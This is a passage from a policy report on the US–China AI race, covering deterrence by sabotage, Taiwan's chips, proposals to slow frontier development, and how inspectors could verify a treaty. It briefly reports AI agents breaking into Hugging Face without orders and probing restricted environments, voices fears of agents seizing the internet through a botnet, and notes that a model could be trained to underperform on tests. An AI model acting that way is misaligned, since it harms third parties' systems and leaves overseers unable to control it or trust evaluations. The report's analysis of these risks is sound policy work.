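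The leader could also be the one to attack. Its advantage is greatest while it alone has AGI, and it knows that period will end. In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That seems plausible, since a leader with AGI might already have better weapons, while a follower would have to attack before anyone knew whether the leader's project would work.

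The nuclear age offers some reassurance that a rival's progress need not provoke an attack. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed using them on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States attacked neither country. Israel did bomb an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq, unlike China today, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

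What leaders believe about AI may matter as much as what it can do. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the RAND study, sets out the conditions that push states toward preventive military action. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discusses it in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. Asked whether the race makes war more likely, he answers, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He thinks this puts AI policy experts in a trap, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could also make an attack more tempting. That risk is a good reason not to tell leaders that a few months' lead will bring lasting dominance, since the evidence for that is weak.

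Secrecy can lead to war even if neither side is rising in power. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about an even chance. Fearon notes that Japan couldn't correct the Russians without giving away its plans. A country with a powerful new hacking tool would have the same problem, because demonstrating the tool would show its rival what to fix. This may make the years before AGI especially dangerous, a possibility that *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers.

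### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the AI company Scale when the paper was published. They argue that any state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have brought a devastating reply. They say MAIM already describes the great powers' position, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

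Their proposed ladder of actions has five rungs:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
- covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them;
- physical attacks on the same targets;
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

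Such threats can prevent a war only if each side can see what the other is building and can disrupt it. Each must also know what would provoke an attack, and both must be able to stop an attack from growing into a war.

Seeing the rival's project is probably the easiest part. Satellites can photograph large data centers, and Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that American security can prevent it. The main objection is that a model can improve without new construction visible to satellites, as GLM-5.3 did. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that spies might still notice the improvement, and that a state threatened with sabotage has a reason to accept inspections.

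Officials who know about a project may still not act if they don't understand what it could lead to. IAPS points out that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Beijing could therefore watch a dangerous project for months without trying to stop it.

States can probably disrupt each other's AI projects. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers could also damage a training run without anyone noticing, because even normal runs are unpredictable. AI companies' defenses don't look strong, given the flaws that OpenAI's agents found when they tested the company's restricted environments.

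It is less clear how much a successful attack would achieve. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's site at Horinger. That is less than a tenth of US computing power. Destroying it would badly hurt the companies that use it, but most American AI development could continue. Sabotage may do even less lasting damage. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not stop it permanently.

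Hendrycks and colleagues can accept this objection, because they don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope governments will use the time to agree on inspections and, eventually, on slow, jointly supervised development. A short delay could also matter a great deal in a close race, since sabotage that delayed an American company by seven months would erase a typical lead over China.

Deciding what should trigger an attack is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave ordinary AI services alone and threaten projects that could lead to a monopoly on power, above all fully autonomous AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. But automation is arriving gradually. Officials in Beijing would have to decide when, between OpenAI's research intern and the fully automated researcher it hopes to build, the project had become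 intolerable. Officials in Washington might not realize that it had reached that point.

The two governments could negotiate the line in advance and use AI inspectors to check compliance. An inspector would read a developer's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, so neither side would learn the other's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative. Even if it worked, the governments would have to agree on which models to forbid.

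*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), evaluates mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a counterpart of mutual assured destruction. The comparison is weakest on what triggers an attack. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, and its target is a project that has not yet harmed anyone and may never work. A leader might reasonably doubt that a rival would carry out such an attack.

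An attack could also grow into a war. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities, relying on cyberattacks where possible, and making sure both sides understand the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* still counts military escalation as a danger of this deterrence scheme. Better security against theft could also make deterrence more violent. According to the same paper, if companies made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

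Accidents could also look like sabotage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. If they had broken into Alibaba's systems instead, Beijing might well have blamed Washington. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September could help in such a case, if each side believed the other's explanation.

Spying and covert sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as policy, because they are cheap and easy to deny. But it is much more doubtful that the threat of them would stop a government from finishing a project it considered vital.

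Some critics would put less weight on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever leads the race. In the bargaining model, resilience makes the shift in power smaller. A country that could withstand its rival's new weapons would lose less by falling behind, so it would have less reason to attack.

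### Could AI take away nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect neither country to start a war over AI. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than half of whatever the two were fighting over, and in Powell's model no shift in power justifies a war that destructive. An AI system that let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces before they could fire would remove this protection.

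Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that AI could give a state over a rival. The state might get weapons that let it subdue the rival without affecting the rival's nuclear forces, such as a cyberattack that suddenly shuts down power and water. Or it might upset the nuclear balance by using AI to find submarines at sea and missile launchers on land, build defenses that stop a retaliatory strike, or confuse the enemy's commanders about what is happening.

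A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly. Suppose that a country has 100 launchers hidden on trucks and submarines, and that the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A missile shield would help the attacker. If the attacker destroyed each launcher with 99% probability and the shield stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles, the chance that no missile got through would rise from 37% to 90%. The attacker would still face a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city.

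An attack on the enemy's command system is more worrying because it could disable all the launchers at once. But the attacker could never rehearse it on the real system, and the enemy might have changed that system since the attacker last looked. A leader who ordered the attack would risk losing whole cities if the software failed.

To find submarines or stop missiles, a country would need to build sensors and interceptors as well as better AI models. The hardware takes years to build, and a rival could use that time to build decoys and more launchers. The tools Hendrycks and colleagues describe for confusing an enemy could also help a defender hide its missiles. A lead of five to nine months is therefore very unlikely to end either country's ability to retaliate. This is less certain over ten or twenty years, particularly for China, whose arsenal is much smaller than America's.

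Fear could make war more likely long before the technology worked. A government that expected to lose its missiles in a first strike might prepare to launch them as soon as its radars indicated an attack, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous. Fearon shows that no peaceful arrangement is stable if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. The threat of nuclear retaliation keeps those costs very high. He finds that in July 1914, European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first but didn't conclude from it that war was inevitable. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

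### Taiwan and the supply of chips

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and might go to war over it even if AI didn't exist. But Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the AI chips that American companies need, according to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but that site is still far from a real substitute, according to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*.

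Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. In February 2026, its analysts didn't think war was imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a year earlier that many analysts saw at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade.

Analysts seem to disagree about which side would suffer more. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. Both could be right. Epoch used tables of what industries buy from each other to follow chips of all kinds through whole economies, while Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned with the best AI chips. Export controls already keep most of these out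 of China, so it would have fewer to lose.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage in AI. It probably wouldn't do so quickly, because American companies would keep the chips they already have. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 1.8 million, including smuggled chips. If American supplies had stopped completely at that point and Huawei had gone on producing 880,000 a year, China would have needed

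(14 − 1.8) / 0.88 ≈ 14 years

to catch up. Many of the American chips would wear out sooner than that, and Huawei's production should grow. On the optimistic projections for 2030, about one year's output would close the 2025 gap. The United States would therefore have several years to replace its lost supply, though its developers would find it much harder to keep increasing their compute.

The United States also has weaknesses outside AI. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that China's growing output of older, simpler chips could drive other producers out of business. Cars, appliances and weapons need these chips, and finding new suppliers can take years. China has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, which chipmakers need. *AI Supply Chains*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, reports that these restrictions have not yet directly reduced chip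 production.

Many people in Taiwan hope that the chip industry protects the island, an idea called the silicon shield. China's industry would suffer badly if the factories stopped, and the United States has a strong reason to defend them. China also could not count on capturing them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, argues that one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip production, and that China would struggle to get TSMC's engineers to cooperate. China's own chip factories would probably suffer less from a war, but the main effect would be to deprive everyone of Taiwan's chips.

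The same facts could make an attack more tempting if China wanted to deny chips to the United States. The better American export controls work, the less China would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped. If Beijing thought American companies were about to use Taiwanese chips to gain lasting dominance in AI, cutting off the supply might look safer than bombing data centers in the United States, though it would still risk war.

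Taiwan's chip factories also make a compromise harder. Powell shows that states may fight over a source of power, such as a mountain pass, because whoever gives it up will be weaker in later disputes. For this reason, Washington could not easily accept Chinese control of TSMC, whatever Beijing promised about future sales.

For the next few years, dependence on Taiwan's chips probably gives China more reason to avoid attacking the island than to attack it. China's economy is badly exposed, and an attack would have little effect on the chips that American developers already own. Beijing also has a reason to wait, because it expects to make more of its own chips later. That reason would disappear if Chinese leaders became convinced AI would decide the rivalry within a year or two.

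Both governments are trying to depend less on Taiwan's chips, and success could weaken the protection they give the island. New chip factories in Arizona would make the United States safer if a war came, but Washington would have less reason to defend Taiwan if American factories could replace TSMC's. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* presents China becoming independent first as the greater concern, because a disruption would then hurt the United States much more. Domino Theory describes the AI race and the military tension around Taiwan as intensifying each other.

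## Slowing down, alone or by agreement

Pacing means slowing frontier development to leave time for safety work. A company that pauses for a few weeks loses little ground to China, but if the whole American industry slowed down for a year or more, the US would lose much more of its lead. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to make pacing possible, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

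### Amodei's argument and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, he says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. Epoch's index doesn't yet show this speedup. Second, he worries about agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. He thinks that in six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

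He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them about these dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's.
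- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and check that they comply.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models, and he would accept democracies slowing down only by as much as their lead over China. As Qian notes, he therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

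In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal and that President Trump rejected it. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep China short of chips while asking it to cooperate.

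In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on the pace of AI development would favor whichever company was ahead when it took effect, which is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set it.

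In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without showing how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If a short Chinese lead would do little lasting harm, as the evidence on factories and armed forces suggests, the United States could slow down more than Amodei allows. The risk would be greater if AI research had begun to accelerate by itself.

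### What a year at half speed would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is seven months ahead and its companies work at half speed for a year. They make six months' worth of normal progress. If China's pace doesn't change, it makes 12 months' worth, and the American lead falls to one month.

Chinese developers learn from American models, however, so an American slowdown should slow them too. Suppose that half of China's pace depends on the leader's. China then works at

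0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

of its normal speed and makes nine months' worth of progress. The United States keeps a lead of four months.

For other cases, let L be the starting lead in months, T the length of the slowdown, s the American speed as a fraction of normal, and d the share of China's pace that depends on America's. Then

remaining lead = L − T × (1 − s) × (1 − d).

With a seven-month lead, this gives:

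| Share of China's pace that depends on America's | Lead after a year at half speed | Time until China catches up, at half speed | Time until China catches up, after a complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 14 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 2.5 months | 19 months | 9 months |
| Half | 4 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 5.5 months | 56 months | 28 months |

Nobody has measured d. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead, d would be one half.

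China might not slow down right away, because its developers could keep learning from models that American companies had already released. If China kept its normal pace for the first six months and then slowed to three-quarters of that pace, the American lead at the end of the year would be 2.5 months instead of four.

A slowdown would also distort the usual measure of the lag. In the case where the lead shrinks to four months, China ends the year at a level that American companies reached four months into the slowdown, eight months earlier. An analyst using Epoch's method would report that the lag had grown from seven months to eight. Officials could easily conclude that the slowdown had not reduced the US lead, although the gap in ability had shrunk by almost half. The gap in index points would be a better measure of the lead.

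### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined how Chinese developers would respond to two kinds of American slowdown, building on work by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, and Forethought. It put China's lag at nine months by taking Epoch's average of seven and adding two for the time American companies hold back their best models. It estimated that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without help from American work, and concluded that the United States could probably slow down on its own and stay ahead.

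Under the first option, the government limits what developers can use, for example by capping compute for research or restricting the use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk expects this to cost a good part of the lead but not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute costs less progress than one might expect. In the lag formula used earlier, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, halving it costs

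ln(2) / ln(15) ≈ 0.26 years,

or about three months. Cutting it to a fifth costs about seven months, the whole of a typical lead. These are one-time losses only if training methods keep improving at the same rate. With less compute for experiments they would probably improve more slowly, and the loss would grow each year.

Under the second option, companies keep building models but hold them back longer for safety tests. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because abilities inside the companies keep growing. If following American work saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delay releases by another six, Chinese developers lose about six months of newer models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to stay about the same or widen. American companies would lose revenue, but those sales wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

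Delaying releases would do little to prevent accidents that happen before release. For example, a longer wait would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test. Until Chinese releases slowed down too, a six-month delay could also shrink a seven-month gap between American and Chinese public models to one month, and alarmed politicians might demand an end to the policy just when it was working. Meanwhile, a few companies would have powerful models that nobody else could use or examine.

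Both options work better if China depends heavily on American models. Measures against distillation widen the lead, but if they succeed, a later American slowdown will slow China less. ChinaTalk doubts that these measures will fully succeed. Chinese resellers known as "transfer stations" provide access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.

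### Proposals for an American speed limit

The AI Futures Project describes four rules that the US government could impose, most of them enforced by outside auditors with extensive access to the companies:

| Rule | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. |
| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute goes to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving models. |
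| Older models for research | Companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, which must stay below a set level. |

If companies must publish the work they do with their safety compute, auditors don't need to decide whether a project is really about safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. Those competitors include Chinese companies, so the rule would help China catch up unless it kept valuable methods out of the published work.

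The project considers the risk limit the best of the four if assessors do their job well, because it rewards companies for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. It is also the hardest to apply fairly, because companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked.

As an example, the project imagines a limit of about 1% a month for each of three companies, during an 18-month advance from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If the risks are independent, the total is

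1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%,

close to the 40% that the project thinks the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China. The project's example assumes a 75% risk at full speed. But if the slowdown stretched the 18 months to 30, the same monthly limit would permit a total risk of about 60%. The monthly limit would have to fall as the slowdown got longer.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) relies more on the US lead in compute than on its lead in months. He thinks the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. When their models are equally good, he estimates, the American developer's research is about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. An American company could therefore give up some of its lead,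 match the Chinese company's research speed with less than a third of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

His other argument is that the United States could deploy far more AI than China even if their models were equal. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the ratio of what was left would be

(9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17.

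If three American companies each spent that much, the ratio would still be 15. Parrack also thinks pacing might reduce overall speed only slightly, since accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from theft.

IFP would wait longer before slowing anyone. It proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would push a company to move people and compute to other work, such as new applications, only if the company crossed a threshold. This would cause little disruption if automation turned out to be harmless. But OpenAI and Anthropic measure most of their own automation, so a government that relied on their figures could act too late.

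In November Amodei followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this plan makes sense only if careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small, and that Amodei mostly asserts they can without arguing for it. If they can't, a law that only slowed companies down would delay the danger without removing it.

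Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AI development should slow down sharply now. They are confident that it should once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median estimates for when companies will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030. All of them want to try milder slowdowns now so that auditors get some practice.

### Would any slowdown hand China the lead?

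Trump has argued against slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If he is right, even a small chance of losing the lead could outweigh months of extra safety work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

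Parrack considers the objection that China could also respond to an American slowdown by pooling its chips. At the end of 2025, all the AI chips in China, including smuggled ones, had slightly more computing power than OpenAI's. Combining them would have been difficult, because they belong to many owners and Huawei's chips need different software from Nvidia's. But the Chinese government might try if it thought it could win, and American companies might not be free to pool their own chips in response.

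The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China came too close. This would work only if officials had enough warning. Estimates of a single model's position can be wrong by two months, and China may have unreleased models that are better than its public ones. Suppose the United States had a seven-month lead and planned to resume full speed when it fell to four. It could develop AI at half speed for six months if China's pace didn't change, or for a year if half of China's pace depended on America's.

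A slowdown of that length would probably not give China the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion about safety rules, citing America's advantage of about ten to one in compute. It would be much riskier for the United States alone to run at half speed for several years, partly because China would have time to build more chips.

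Some opponents of pacing also hold two views that are hard to reconcile. mtslive's *America First* notes that people who insist on global coordination usually do so because they fear being overtaken, but sometimes also say that Chinese progress depends on American models. If China depends on them that much, it will slow down when American companies do.

Qian objects that no lead is ever judged large enough. She adds that one way to widen the gap is to let AI speed up AI research, which is what Amodei wants to restrain. Officials could at least be held to a number chosen in advance, such as the four months above, though they could still change it after the next surprising Chinese release.

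### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to check compliance. It was easy to accept because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision.

The Trump administration's talks with China on AI grew out of trade negotiations. In September 2026, teams led by Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during economic consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the consultations as candid and constructive. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two sides to discuss pacing, sharing AI research and agreeing on which safety concerns were urgent.

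The governments announced something narrower after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. They agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI" and sets the next meeting "by" rather than "in" November.

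The incident channel still lacks most of its rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents at home. The governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to handle the messages. An AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely case. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

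Such a channel would not slow either side's development, and a government could stay silent about an incident that would reveal a secret project. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

On November 10, Bessent said the countries also expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

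Bessent's account of the unwritten military understanding reached there leaves it unclear whether small operations are covered. He told CNBC that humans should take part in "any" military decision made with AI, but also that the ban on autonomy covered "major" military actions. The second version could permit a drone to choose its own target in a small operation. Kitsch Liao told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever a machine recommended.

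The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. He didn't say what they would require or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That same week in Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation", and his Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It isn't clear whether that meeting took place.

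### How inspectors could check a limit

None of these agreements limits how powerful a model either country may build. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would set such a limit. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the start of this report would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit.

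To enforce such a limit, inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could compare chipmakers' production records with customs data and buyers' accounts, then visit data centers to count the chips. MIRI would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered, monitored facility. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty could exempt smaller groups.

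The inspectors would next check what the registered chips were doing. Thousands of chips that train one model together constantly exchange large volumes of updates to its weights. Chips that answer users can work in small groups and send out little more than text. A network tap, which measures or copies the data on a cable, could help inspectors tell the two uses apart. Engineers could also modify a data center so that its chips could run models but not train them.

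For permitted training, the developer could keep a record of the run and saved copies of the weights from different stages. Shavit proposed a system of this kind in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Inspectors pick segments of the run at random, repeat them, and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. If a share f of the segments is false, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is

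1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 of them catches the fraud about 95% of the time. In a run with 10,000 segments, inspectors would repeat less than 1% of the work.

They would also need to do this without learning a company's secrets. In one method, a sealed part of the chip signs a record of the program the chip ran. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks software checks like these should work against companies, which are unlikely to tamper with the chips in their own data centers. A government might well tamper with its chips, so checks on it would need sturdier hardware.

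Finally, inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues combine these methods with security features in chips and separate monitoring devices. They identify six largely independent layers of verification, so a cheater who defeated one would still have to get past the others. They warn that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to break it.

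### What a cheater could hide

Unregistered chips are the most obvious problem. A thousand hidden H100s could reach MIRI's limit in 29 days, and 100,000 could do it in seven hours. The low end of Epoch's estimate of chips smuggled into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing may not know where all of them are, so even an honest declaration could miss enough chips to break the treaty many times over.

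Better methods would also weaken a fixed limit on training compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by half or two-thirds each year, a permitted run soon produces a model that used to require a forbidden run. At a threefold gain a year, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after two years what 9 × 10²⁴ achieve today. MIRI's draft therefore bans dangerous research as well as large training runs. The research ban is much harder to verify, because a few researchers with a modest number of chips can test an idea almost anywhere.

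Post-training creates another gap, because it can make a model much more dangerous without a new base model, as when Zhipu turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. In reinforcement learning, most of the compute can go into generating attempts at practice problems, and chips doing this look much like chips serving customers. A company could even pay an outside firm to run the attempts and send back the best ones. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes forbidding companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors would have to check where all the training data came from.

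If a treaty limited measured ability instead of compute, a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests. The project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing how the developer had trained it.

An agreement could also collapse after years of compliance. By then both countries might have large stocks of chips used only to serve customers, and could switch them all to training at once. In its longer plan for an international slowdown, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to reduce this danger.

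### How the lead affects willingness to sign

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

The two sides would also want different kinds of limits. A freeze at current levels would leave China seven months behind, while a fixed ceiling that both could advance to would let China catch up and end the American lead. This choice matters more the longer the lead is. American chip controls make a freeze harder for Beijing to accept, because China would be giving up the chance to catch up while Washington kept trying to hold it back.

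Fast detection matters more when the lead is short. Suppose both sides agree to stop, China secretly continues at its normal pace, and inspectors take four months to notice. If the United States started seven months ahead, it would still lead by three months, but if it started one month ahead, it would be three months behind. While China trails, it has no lead to absorb a delay in detection, and four months of American cheating would widen the gap from seven months to 11. Beijing would therefore have reason to demand at least as much access to American data centers as Washington wanted to Chinese ones.

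A long slowdown by the United States alone would use up the lead that makes an agreement safer for it to sign. Washington would probably be better placed to negotiate while it was still several months ahead, although it might decide that with a comfortable lead it didn't need a treaty. The verification tools would have to be ready by then. The AI Futures Project warns that without them, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time to convince the other that it had stopped.
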